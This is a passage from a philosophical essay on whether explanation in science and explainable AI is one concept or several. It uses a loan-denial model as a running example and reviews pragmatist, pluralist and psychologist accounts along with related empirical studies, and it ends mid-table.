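Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, presents the case for separate concepts in order to reject it. He discusses three, since he merges the communicative and cognitive senses. Explanation as communication is meant to produce understanding, so it should follow the rules of good teaching. Explanation as representation is meant to capture patterns, and is better the more phenomena it covers. Explanation in the objective sense concerns whatever produces the phenomenon, so precision and depth matter most. Each also seems to occur without the others. Global warming explains the rising sea level even if nobody has a theory of it, and the theory of evolution explains why elephants have long trunks even if the audience is toddlers who can't understand it.

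Hochstein replies that every scientific explanation has all three as dimensions. Pointing at a pot of boiling water does not explain boiling, even though everything that makes the water boil is in the pot. Models also rely on facts that they leave out. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow without describing their molecules, but physicists need to know about the molecules to know when the equations apply. The standard equations fail for liquid crystals, whose molecules are often shaped like rods. Understanding also requires getting something right, which is why chemists understand combustion and alchemists only felt that they did. As for the toddlers, Hochstein thinks that a scientific explanation has to be intelligible to working scientists, not to everyone.

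This is a good argument that the three depend on one another, but that does not make them one concept, just as buying depends on selling but is a different thing. The reply about toddlers is also hard to apply to AI, because an applicant has to be able to understand a lender's letter, while a model of a neural circuit may only have to make sense to neuroscientists.

Still, Hochstein's view is a better guide to interpreting scores. Suppose a letter clearly attributes the denial to low income, which the model does not use. If there are separate concepts of explanation, a tester who measures clarity can call the letter a good explanation in the communicative sense and stop there. On Hochstein's view, clarity is one dimension of explanation, so the letter is a bad explanation with a good feature. That description is more accurate because the applicant wants to know the real reason for the denial.

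The dimensions can conflict, because adding accurate detail often makes an explanation harder to understand. Even Hodgkin and Huxley described their model inconsistently, calling it both a sufficient explanation of a wide range of phenomena and a mere "empirical description" in the same paper. Hochstein has no formula for resolving such conflicts. He compares evaluating an explanation to buying a car, where the buyer checks whatever looks doubtful and assumes that the rest meets the standards required for sale. This is reasonable in a mature science, where journals and laboratories do some of the checking, but risky for AI explanations, which researchers have often supported only with anecdotes.

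### What makes them all explanations?

Rice and Rohwer start from a dilemma that Christopher Pincock raised for pluralists in 2018. If all explanations share a feature that makes them explanations, then a theory of that feature looks like a single theory of explanation, and pluralism fails. If they have nothing in common, it is unclear why they all count as explanations.

Some philosophers accept that there is no unifying theory of explanation. Margaret Morrison doubts that any philosophical theory could capture explanation. Marc Lange, whom Reutlinger and colleagues quote, does not treat even non-causal explanations as all working in the same way. Den Boef and van Woudenberg say that if a unifying theory is impossible, we should be glad to have a clear view of the different kinds of explanation.

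In Pincock's own solution, every explanation cites something that the explanandum depends on, and the contrast in the question determines which sort of dependence is relevant. To explain why the lender denied this applicant and approved another, one cites a difference between the applications. To explain why this lender's model denies such applicants when another lender's model approves them, one cites a difference between the models. Rice and Rohwer agree that contrasts matter, but they think dependence is not enough for a theory of explanation, because it leaves open which dependence relations explain and why scientists value them.

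Their alternative is the cluster concept. They compile a list of features for each of seven kinds of explanation and argue that, although the lists overlap, no feature is necessary for all explanations. The table leaves out features that appear on only one list.

| Kind | Example | Features it shares with other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Covering-law | This salt dissolved because all salt dissolves in water | Law, truth, makes the result expected |
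| Unificationist | Natural selection accounts for the diversity of life | Law or stable generalisation, truth |
| Causal | Nine of Guam's twelve native bird species died out because people accidentally introduced a snake | Causes, order in time, truth, dependence |
| Mechanistic | A bicycle moves because its pedals drive the wheel through a chain | Causes, order in time, truth, dependence |
| Equilibrium | The sexes are equally common because members of a rarer sex have more chances to mate | Makes the result expected, dependence |
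| Mathematical | A mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among five children | Truth, dependence |
| Statistical | Heights keep the same distribution from one generation to the next | Statistical law, dependence |

Rice and Rohwer give a counterexample to each proposed shared feature. The explanation about the strawberries cites no cause, and the one about the bridges of Königsberg involves no order in time. Biologists often explain things without laws. The properties of a fair coin explain a run of 100 heads without making it likely. An explanation need not be entirely true either, since physicists explain phase changes by assuming, falsely, that substances contain infinitely many particles.

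The counterexample to dependence matters most because the leading monist theory relies on dependence. In it, Julie throws a rock and breaks a classroom window. Michael's rock arrives just afterwards, so the window would have broken anyway. A teacher who wants to know whom to blame can still explain the broken window by saying that Julie threw a rock.

A monist can reasonably reply that the breakage does depend on Julie's throw in one sense. Michael's rock never hit an intact window, and if we hold that fact fixed and take away Julie's throw, the window survives. Rice and Rohwer anticipate this type of reply and answer that the teacher doesn't need this information, and that a dependence may exist without contributing to the explanation. *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism* (Khalifa, Doble and Millson, 2018) also objects to the claim that all explanations support such counterfactuals.

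Rice and Rohwer concede that the covering-law and unificationist lists may not be sufficient for explanation. They treat the other five lists as sufficient, and all five include dependence, so their survey would support the monist if it were not for the broken window example. To accommodate that example, they need another sufficient set, the causal list without dependence, and they do not say what keeps that set from admitting irrelevant causes such as the chalk on the billiard ball.

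The same issue arises for the loan. Removing only the late payment or only the recent inquiries does not reverse the denial, so a metric that removes one feature at a time and checks whether the decision changes would score both at zero. Most people would probably still call the late payment part of the reason. The metric's designer has to decide whether people are mistaken or the test is missing something.

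Rice and Rohwer's answer to Pincock also defends less than Colombo wants, because it allows many kinds of explanation but only one concept. A pluralist about concepts could instead appeal to features that all explanations plausibly share, such as answering a why-question and containing some truth. Rice and Rohwer mention these features but dismiss them as too undemanding to guide anyone. Yet they may be all the pluralist needs, because they account for our using one word and leave open whether there are several standards for a successful answer. Pincock's dilemma therefore does not refute the several-concepts view, though escaping the dilemma is no evidence that the view is true.

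### Four types of AI explanation

In work on AI, pluralism usually concerns types of explanation. Yao sorts explanations by whether they concern the model's mechanisms or its social setting, and by whether they concern a particular case or something general. Each of the four resulting types points to a different place where someone could intervene. Yao wants to judge explanations by how well they support the intervention people have in mind.

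| Type | Question about the loan model | Where to intervene | What the explanation must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What in the model led to this denial? | The trained model | What contributed to this output |
| Expectation | How does the model generally treat high utilisation? | The model's design | Regularities that hold across many cases |
| Explication | Can this applicant understand the denial? | The presentation | What improves this person's understanding |
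| Role | Should a lender use this model for such decisions? | Procedures and rules around the model | Whether its use fits what society expects of that role |

Yao counts Shapley values as diagnostic explanations, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect an output. Expectation explanations come from models with a simple structure, robustness guarantees and efforts to remove bias from the data. Researchers can work on explication by improving an interface or measuring how understandable people find an explanation. Role explanations draw on human review, plans to limit risk, and regulation.

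No type can substitute for another. If a patient receives the wrong prescription, the fact that a doctor wrote it shows that the prescriber was entitled to prescribe, but finding out what went wrong requires asking whether the doctor misjudged the case or used a faulty instrument. Yao makes a similar point about air crashes. A flight recorder shows the state of the plane just before the accident, but investigators also examine the crew, the maintenance and the operating procedures, and they recommend changes. Yao would therefore prefer to call most current methods "AI model diagnostics", so that nobody mistakes their results for a full explanation.

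The types depend on one another. If a letter does not match what the model computed, an applicant who understands the letter perfectly has still understood something false. Yao therefore wants explications to rest on accurate diagnostics. A role explanation may need support from both explications and expectations, but a model that is simple and easy to understand can still be the wrong model to use for a decision.

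The scheme has two problems. First, two networks that produce the same scores but have different internals would have identical Shapley values. If diagnostic explanations are supposed to expose inner mechanisms, as Yao says, Shapley values do not qualify. If they only have to identify influential inputs, "diagnostic" covers at least two kinds of explanation that need different tests. Second, a role explanation often justifies using a model without explaining any of its outputs. A regulator could accept that the lender is entitled to use the model and still not know why it denied this loan.

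It is also unclear whether Yao is a pluralist about concepts. Yao says that the types have different evaluative criteria and that none includes the others. But Yao also says that they all identify relationships people can manipulate, an idea from Woodward's theory of causes. A monist could accept most of the table as one standard applied to four targets. Explication fits this reading least well, because Yao thinks the understanding an explanation gives people can be assessed separately from the accuracy of its content.

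### From philosophical plurality to plurality in AI

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) rejects the inference that there must be many kinds of explanation in AI because philosophers have found many kinds in science. Machine learning differs from science and mathematics, so explanations of machine-learning models could be more uniform than scientific explanations, or they could vary in other ways.

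Räz does think they vary, but for reasons that come from machine learning. He separates the data, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes the function, and the procedure that trains the model. One can then classify an explanation by which of these it explains and which it uses to do so. A saliency map uses a trained model to explain one output. Other explanations use the model and its training to explain the whole function. Information about the model's insides may therefore be relevant to applicants who care only about the decision, contrary to a common assumption, because the best explanation of the decision may include it.

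The usual metrics cannot score some of these explanations. One of Räz's examples is why large neural networks do well on new data when they have so many adjustable parameters that one would expect them to fit only their training examples. In 2024 he found no satisfactory answer. Any answer would probably be statistical, and removing features from an input would not test it.

Räz also warns against using philosophical theories to certify the quality of explanations. Philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation good, so a method's output can fit one of their theories without being a good explanation. Hempel's theory is the clearest example, since it counts some deductions as explanations even though they explain nothing. A metric based on a philosophical theory is open to the same counterexamples as the theory.

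If there are several legitimate standards, one might worry that nobody can say what a good explanation is, or that anyone can defend a bad one by inventing a standard for it. Räz thinks that plurality need not make the notion trivial. There could be a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation and a limited set of acceptable answers to each, with a clear account of why each answer explains. He calls this a "heterogeneous theory of explanations" and says that nobody has identified the sets yet. The worry therefore has only a partial answer so far. Even without a complete theory, some answers are clearly unacceptable. If an applicant asks which small changes would have led to approval, the answer has to be based on where the model's decision changes, even if the applicant would prefer a different answer.

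### Several types and a single ranking

If AI explanations come in types with different standards, each type needs its own metrics. Yao leaves their development to later work and expects the social sciences to be especially important for explication and role explanations. Researchers can test a diagnostic claim about one output by removing features from the input. A claim about how the model treats high utilisation in general needs tests over many applications, including unusual ones. To test an explication, researchers have to find out what people understand, which they can't learn from experiments on the model alone. Much of the evidence for a role explanation is about the lender, including who reviews denials and whether the rules allow the lender to use the model this way.

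A single ranking of explanation methods ignores these differences. Suppose testers score two letters for accuracy and clarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The first gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, and the second gets 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the second letter has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. If accuracy counts double, the first does, 0.73 to 0.63. The measurements don't determine the weights. Averaging also conflicts with Yao's requirement that an explication rest on an accurate diagnosis. It would be more sensible to reject letters below some level of accuracy and then compare the rest for clarity.

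This argument against a single ranking does not require several concepts of explanation. A monist can accept that AI explanations answer different questions and therefore refuse to rank a counterfactual for an applicant against a developer's account of the training process. The two views differ when metrics conflict over the same explanandum and the same question. A monist should then look for a mistake in one of the metrics or a difference in what they specify. A pluralist allows that both metrics may be sound even after testers have ruled out both possibilities. Neither the variety of scientific explanations nor the ambiguity of the word "explanation" establishes that sound metrics can conflict in this way, so it is better to check for mistakes and differences in specification before attributing a conflict to different concepts.

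## The view that the purpose decides what counts as an explanation

On the purpose-first view, what counts as an explanation depends on the question someone asks and how they intend to use the answer. Philosophers call this pragmatism about explanation. Monists such as Hempel accepted that an audience's interests affect which explanations are helpful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pragmatists also think that interests or context belong in the theory of explanation itself, and that traditional theories fail because they leave them out. A theory can link explanation to useful goals without being pragmatist in this sense. Woodward's theory links it to manipulation and control, but whether one thing explains another still does not depend on who is asking.

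### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The words "Why did the lender deny this loan?" can express many such questions. To identify one of them, we have to specify three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

- Pₖ is the topic, the fact that the questioner asks about.
- X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic.
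- R is the relevance relation, which settles what sort of reason the questioner wants.

Van Fraassen illustrates the contrast class with the question of why Adam ate the apple. Someone may want to know why he ate the apple rather than the pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it. Eve's offering him an apple answers the first question, but answering the second requires knowing his motives. Van Fraassen's example for the relevance relation is the question of why blood circulates through the body. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, but to requests for different sorts of reason.

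A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It implies that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. Here van Fraassen disagrees with monists, who think "because" always introduces something like a cause, a law or a dependence.

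Some why-questions deserve a correction instead of an answer. If the lender denied both applicants, nobody can explain why it denied one rather than the other. A why-question arises only if the beliefs that people take for granted in the conversation imply that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and don't rule out every relevant answer.

Van Fraassen evaluates answers by how probable they are, how strongly they favour the topic over the alternatives, and how they compare with other answers. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Within each department, the rates are about the same. The university rejected Janet, who applied to study history. Her sex seems to favour that outcome, but once we know her department, her sex makes no further difference to the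 probability. The department is therefore a better explanation of her rejection. Van Fraassen has no formula for weighing these criteria, and he doubts the value of combining them into a single measurement. He is less confident about this part of his theory than about his analysis of questions.

### Two contrasts for one denial

Suppose the lender in our example approved two other applicants, B and C. Both have a short credit history, like the applicant whose loan it denied.

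| Question | Features of the approved applicant | Their score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why deny this applicant rather than B? | Short history, high utilisation | 4 | Past delinquency and many recent inquiries |
| Why deny this applicant rather than C? | Short history, past delinquency, many recent inquiries | 5.5 | High utilisation |

Both rows have the same topic and the same relevance relation, since each question asks which difference between the applicants led to the different decisions. Only the contrast class changes. High utilisation cannot answer the question about B, because B has it too, and the late payment and the inquiries cannot answer the question about C, because C has them too. A metric for scoring "high utilisation" as an explanation therefore needs a fixed contrast, because the contrast determines which question is being answered.

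A monist can accept all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a contrast class only specifies more exactly what someone wants explained, and both answers follow from the same scoring formula. Monism would face a problem only if interests still affected what explains a fact after someone had fully specified it. The dispute is therefore mainly about the relevance relation.

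Van Fraassen tries to show that interests can reverse the direction of an explanation. In his story, a tower casts a long shadow over a terrace. The owner explains the shadow by the tower's height, but a maid says the owner built it so high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the place where he first declared his love. In that context, the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the owner's desire for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They are right, since the desire came before the tower and led him to build it. The story therefore doesn't show that the direction of explanation depends on who is asking.

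### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein's theory, which he published in 1983, starts from what people do when they explain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, someone who explains must intend to make the answer to some question understandable. Achinstein represents the resulting explanation as a pair, for example:

(The moon's gravity causes the tides; explaining why there are tides)

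The pair consists of a proposition that answers the question and the type of act it belongs to. The theory is broader than van Fraassen's because it also covers explaining the rules of chess or the meaning of a word.

For Achinstein, an explanation is correct if its proposition is true, and good if it also suits the interests and abilities of its audience. A lender that sends every applicant the full scoring formula gives a correct explanation that many of them cannot use. If the lender instead sends a clear letter attributing a rejection to low income, which the model does not use, the explanation is incorrect. Since Achinstein requires only that the explainer intend to produce understanding, a letter can be an explanation even if nobody reads it.

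Achinstein's main example is Ernest Rutherford's 1911 explanation of how atoms scatter alpha particles. Rutherford assumed that an atom's positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus, and derived from this the amount of scattering at each angle. Someone could instead have offered only the scattering formula, without mentioning the structure of the atom. Achinstein thinks that such an explanation could satisfy the traditional criteria and still be worse, because physicists at the time wanted an explanation at the subatomic level. He conjectures that any universal set of criteria for good scientific explanations will face counterexamples.

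The example does not establish that how good an explanation is depends on anyone's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that facts about atoms may have made the nucleus relevant, whatever physicists wanted. The standard for a good explanation would then vary from case to case because the facts vary. This view also makes sense for neural networks. If two networks agree on ordinary applications but differ on unusual ones, the reason lies in their internals, even if nobody has thought to ask about them.

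### The objection that anything can explain anything

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen's theory lets almost anything count as an explanation. The theory places no formal restriction on the relevance relation R, so for any two true propositions, one can define a relation under which the first is the only relevant answer to a question about the second. In their best-known example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other days of that year, and R is "astral influence". A true description of the positions of the stars and planets that day then counts as an explanation of his death. By the same method, one could explain the loan denial by the day of the week the application arrived.

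Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, answer that this objection misreads van Fraassen, as the philosopher Alan Richardson had already argued. They quote his statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests select among them. Since astrology is not accepted science, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy before he evaluates any answers. Lloyd and Anderson add that Kitcher and Salmon also reject it by appealing to what science currently accepts. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also concludes that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

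The reply deals with astrology, but it makes the theory less ambitious. Kitcher and Salmon anticipated that van Fraassen might restrict R, and argued that he would then have to admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe. He wants to avoid this because he thinks explanatory power is a practical advantage of a theory and no sign of its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more simply that if a scientific explanation is whatever uses accepted science and an accepted relevance relation, the theory doesn't help when scientists disagree about whether a model explains something. A defender can reply that no other theory helps more in such cases.

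That complaint matters a great deal for AI. Researchers can easily exclude the day of the week as irrelevant if the model never receives it. But they disagree about what makes a feature relevant: that removing it changes the output, that it would be enough to produce the output by itself, or that the network's internal computation uses it. No accepted science settles this yet, so researchers cannot choose a faithfulness metric by appealing to accepted relevance relations.

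### Explainability for an audience and a purpose

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, apply the purpose-first view to medical AI. They treat explaining as communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that a purpose requires. Someone may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. On their definition, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give the audience the information they need to draw the required inferences. The purposes that matter are those of the people discussing whether the system is explainable, which may differ from the audience's. A regulator can therefore insist that loan applicants should be able to detect errors in their records, even if most applicants only want to know how to get a loan.

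Nyrup and Robinson test the account on a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. Its developers called the model interpretable because it is a linear function of nine features, mostly measurements of known brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson agree that neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier research can draw the inferences they need. But they treat a hospital's decision to deploy the model and a doctor's reasoning about a patient as separate purposes, each with its own requirements.

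An accurate explanation can fail by this standard. In another of their examples, a system predicts traffic jams from camera images. Its simple rule for one junction is that more activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels show a road that leads to the junction, people can work out whether the prediction will still hold when traffic is diverted. But if the pixels are scattered over several cameras, people can learn almost nothing from the rule about when to rely on the prediction, even though it is just as simple and accurate.

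Nyrup and new co-authors have since revised the framework, drawing on research in AI literacy. Their abstract, given in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), describes explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular situation.

### False explanations that serve their purpose

False explanations that serve their purpose are a harder case for the purpose-first view. Nyrup and Robinson adapt an example from Kitcher and Salmon in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose the relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. An account of how the stars influenced the patient may do this well, and Nyrup and Robinson accept that it would then be a good explanation.

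They make this less alarming by comparing "good explanation" to "big". Something 18 centimetres long is big for an insect and small for a human, but once we fix the standard, whether it is big is not a matter of opinion. Accuracy is one of the purposes of most medical conversations, so the astrological story fails in them. They also think that giving relatives only a comforting story is paternalistic and possibly manipulative, and that this is a stronger criticism than saying astrology never explains anything.

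The loan example suggests that false explanations can serve a purpose in two different ways. Suppose a letter tells the applicant that the lender denies everyone with high utilisation. This is false, since the lender approved applicant B. But if the applicant lowers their utilisation, the lender approves the loan. The letter works because it correctly implies that this denial depended on utilisation, so a monist can easily account for its success.

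Suppose the lender's purpose is to stop applicants from appealing, and it finds that letters blaming low income do this best. Such a letter can succeed even if nothing it says about the denial is true. Van Fraassen could still reject it, because he rules out answers that conflict with accepted background information, and the lender knows how its model works. Achinstein would call it an incorrect explanation, but still an explanation. Nyrup and Robinson can object to the lender's purpose, or point out that the letter fails other purposes that matter more. These criticisms are reasonable, but they miss the most obvious one, that low income was not the reason. An applicant who found out would say this without asking what the letter was for. So a purpose can decide which true answer someone needs, but it does not seem to make a false answer an explanation.

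### Choosing means and keeping a record

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applies the principle that people should adopt whatever means further their ends. He describes explainable AI as providing instruments, which are techniques such as counterfactual explanation, to produce explanations of a topic, for a stakeholder, to achieve a goal. If a loan applicant who knows nothing about machine learning asks about the decision, they do not need a detailed account of the model's internal processes. An applicant who is interested in machine learning may ask for both an explanation of the decision and an account of those processes, so knowing the stakeholder is not enough to choose an instrument.

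The goal can rule out an instrument that suits the topic and the stakeholder. Counterfactual explanations help applicants identify and contest bad decisions. But Buchholz reports the objection that they are unsuitable for telling applicants how to get a better result, because they ignore how actions affect things outside the model. Someone who makes the recommended change may change something else that counts against them. The explanation may also cite something the applicant cannot change. "Without the late payment and the inquiries, we would have approved the loan" is useful if the lender's records are wrong, but an applicant who really did pay late cannot undo that.

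Buchholz adds that one can judge an instrument only after stating the end in enough detail. He criticises the EU's data protection regulation and its draft AI Act for requiring transparency without saying in enough detail what it is for. But his account does not settle what counts as an explanation, because he calls any output of these techniques an explanation, whether or not it meets a philosopher's definition. A monist could accept his method for choosing instruments and add that their outputs must be true.

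Different stakeholders may get conflicting answers if each explanation comes from a separate technique. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose keeping one record of a model's behaviour and drawing every explanation from it. They base the record on constructive empiricism, van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory need only be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits everything observable. It need not be true about what lies behind the observations. The record contains observations of the model and a simpler, readable model, called a surrogate, that has to meet three conditions:

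- It must reproduce the original model's output for every recorded observation.
- Its keepers must revise it whenever a new observation conflicts with it.
- They must document their assumptions and revisions so that outsiders can check them.

They built such a record for a neural network, using an algorithm that revises a set of rules as observations arrive. In their running example, a model predicts whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, are old enough to harvest. Developers, fish farmers, auditors and wholesalers ask about the model for different reasons, but the answers they get come from the same record. This resembles van Fraassen's reply on relevance, since the record limits the possible answers and the context selects among them.

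An explanation can fit every past observation and still be false. If the lender's record contained only the denied applicant and the reference applicant, the rule "deny anyone with a past delinquency" would fit both cases. But the rule wrongly implies that the denied applicant would have got the loan without the late payment. Testing that case would expose the mistake and force a revision. The quality of the explanations therefore depends on which cases people have tried. People also cannot use a record of only inputs and outputs to answer questions about the network's internals.

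### A metric for each purpose

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, turn the purpose-first view into formulas for outcome metrics. They complain that common metrics measure features of explanations, such as how few inputs a counterfactual changes, without checking whether anyone benefits. Their general formula for a purpose p is:

Mₚ(ξ) = E[φ(·⁺)], where ·⁺ = Interaction(· | ·, ξ)

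Here ξ is the explanation, and the dots stand for the person, the AI system or the two as a team, depending on the purpose. The plus sign marks the state of that person, system or team after someone has used the explanation, and φ scores that state. E is the average over pairs of people and AI systems from the population of interest. The metric is the expected performance after interaction with the explanation. Kenny and colleagues specify it for five purposes and accept that there may be more.

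| Purpose | Quantity to average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | φ(AI⁺), the performance of the improved system | A developer uses attributions to correct the loan model |
| Knowledge extraction | φ(H⁺), the person's performance after learning | A medical student makes diagnoses after studying a system's rules |
| Reliance calibration | φ(HAI⁺), the performance of person and system together | A loan officer decides when to overrule the model |
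| Actionable recommendation | Follows × Benefit | An applicant acts on advice and gains from it |
| System engagement | Engagement | A viewer watches a film that a service recommends |

For actionable recommendation, "Follows" is 1 if the person takes the advice and 0 if not. Suppose 30% of applicants follow one letter and gain £1,000 each, while 60% follow another and gain £600 each. The average gains per applicant are £300 and £360, so the second letter is better for this purpose, even though each person who follows it gains less. Kenny and colleagues care more about such rankings than about the raw scores, and they recommend including a condition with no explanation.

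None of the formulas includes faithfulness, so an explanation's accuracy affects its score only if it affects the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, whose highlights reveal nothing about its reasoning, could score very well on reliance calibration. Measuring engagement also raises the question of whose purpose counts, since a film service may gain more than the viewer from a persuasive explanation.

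### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could replace the participants. They adapted five human studies, one for each purpose, and ran them on 14 models. They used Spearman's ρ to measure agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no association and −1 for reversed rankings.

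A model can reproduce a ranking without matching people's scores. If it overestimates the effect of every explanation by the same amount, the order does not change. More generally, two explanations stay in the same order if the model's errors for them differ by less than the gap between people's average scores.

That gap can be small. In the study of knowledge extraction, people learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit. Those who saw counterfactual explanations got 63.6% of the test cases right, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. Language models probably know the standard formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues replaced the task with an invented one that had unnamed features, and asked each model 300 questions per condition. Thirteen of the 14 models had a positive ρ, and eight reproduced the human order exactly. This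 is better than chance, but with only three conditions, a random order would match exactly one time in six and give a positive ρ half the time.

The language models matched the human results less well in the model-improvement study. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three dashboards to correct a model's training data. The dashboard that combined information about the data and the model improved accuracy most, followed by the data alone and then the model alone. Each language model had five attempts at a similar task, repeated 100 times. Twelve had a positive ρ, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero for only five. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.50, although they matched the human order perfectly in the knowledge-extraction study. Kenny and colleagues found that models had trouble interpreting the information and learning from feedback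 on earlier attempts.

For reliance calibration, all 14 models had a positive ρ when they had to predict people's incomes from census data. In a second version, they had to identify people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results. Even the income task does not isolate the effect of explanations, because the control condition had no AI advice.

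Agreement was highest for engagement, with an average ρ of 0.76. The models rated how likely they were to watch a film after reading either one of five explanations for the recommendation or no explanation. These ratings are stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than what people later watch.

A higher figure for actionable recommendation means only that a model more consistently prefers plans that require small changes, not that its ratings are closer to people's. Kenny and colleagues asked each model how willing it would be to carry out each of 200 plans for getting a loan, and correlated the answers with how small a change each plan required. All 14 correlations were positive, from 0.15 to 0.76, and the original study had found a moderate correlation in people. The overall average of 0.65 across the five studies includes these figures, so it is not purely a measure of agreement with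 humans.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside studies with people, especially to compare explanations of very different types. Larger samples make a model's ranking more stable, but they cannot correct for consistent differences between how the model and people respond to explanations.

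## Do people require understanding before they call something an explanation?

Suppose the lender's model is a large neural network, and the lender answers the denied applicant with a printout of every weight. The printout is accurate, and together with the application it entails the denial, but nobody can make sense of it. For a monist like Hempel, the printout can still be an explanation, though one that people can't use. According to psychologism, it is an explanation only if it can produce understanding or, on a stronger version, only if someone actually understands the denial because of it.

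### Hempel's dilemma

*Explanation classification depends on understanding* (Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2018) summarises the dilemma Hempel and Oppenheim used to reject psychologism in 1948. They argued that if understanding is subjective, it is a feeling of familiarity or empathy, which is a poor basis for science. Newton's law of gravitation was unfamiliar to everyone when he introduced it, and historians can explain the actions of paranoiacs with whom few readers empathise. If understanding is objective, it consists in knowing a deduction from laws, so requiring an explanation to produce understanding adds nothing to Hempel's theory.

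A third possibility, which the dilemma leaves out, is that understanding is an ability. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (Ylikoski, 2009) connects understanding with being able to answer Woodward's what-if questions, and understanding is deeper when a person can answer more of them and a wider variety. Other people can test this ability, which distinguishes it from a feeling of understanding. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying to laypeople but harder to follow, so the feeling and the ability can differ. Because people differ in their abilities, the requirement that an explanation give somebody this one is substantial.

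Philosophers who reject psychologism also appeal to examples. Craver's example is a computer simulation of the human nervous system that is too complex for anyone to follow. He counts it as an explanation, and many philosophers of science agree. At one meeting of about forty people who study mechanisms, a speaker asked whether a simulation like this had to produce understanding to be an explanation, and only one person raised a hand to say it did. But this argument works only if philosophers use the word "explanation" as scientists and other people do.

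### A model of gamma-ray bursts

Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014), in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, tested that assumption. In their first experiment, people read about a scientist who builds a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts in a distant galaxy. There were three versions of the story:

- **Actual understanding:** the scientist comes to understand the cause of the bursts through the model.
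- **Potential understanding:** nobody understands the cause yet, but a competent scientist who studied the model could.
- **No understanding:** the model is too complex for anyone to understand the cause through it.

In every version the model had other virtues, such as predicting the bursts reliably. US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated how strongly they agreed that the model "constitutes an explanation". The question was about the model itself because even Hempel accepted that explaining something to someone involves psychology. Agreement was significantly higher for the version with actual understanding than for either of the others.

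The potential-understanding version matters most for deciding whether someone must actually understand for something to count as an explanation, but only 58% of its readers said the model was simple enough for other scientists to understand, compared with 85% of those who read about actual understanding. Some of the lower ratings may therefore have come from people who doubted that anyone could understand the model.

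In a second, less direct test, participants read a longer article about a "Dr Brown" and a computer model of gamma-ray bursts. The article never called the model an explanation. Participants then picked out statements that were likely to be true, given what they had read. One statement was that Brown's paper and model "provide an explanation" for the bursts. Lombrozo (2016) reports in *Explanation* that over 80% accepted this statement when Brown understood the bursts, and roughly 50% did in each of the other versions of the article. Practising scientists showed the same pattern, with lower rates overall. Lombrozo describes the task as a test of false memory, but judging what is likely to be true is closer to answering a direct question.

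About half of the lay participants accepted the statement even when nobody would ever understand the bursts, so Waskan and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that laypeople and scientists both require actual understanding.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found a further problem. In the actual-understanding version, Brown detects high-level patterns in the simulations and uses them to make sense of the results, while in the potential-understanding version, nobody has found such patterns yet. Participants may have thought the patterns themselves made the model an explanation, and treated Brown's understanding only as a sign that the patterns existed.

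### Too complex for whom?

Several of the same researchers had already asked whose understanding matters. In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues (2012) analysed answers from 259 people in the United States. Each person read three stories, about the origins of life, colour experiences and gamma-ray bursts, and rated their agreement that a description of the process was an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). People who had taken at least five college science courses formed the "more training" group.

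| Description | Less science training | More science training |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and scientists understand the event through it | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Possibly accurate, and gives understanding of how the event might have occurred | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| The same, but later shown to be false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Only beings with better memory and attention could follow it | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Only beings who can think in extra dimensions could follow it | −0.24 | −0.36 |
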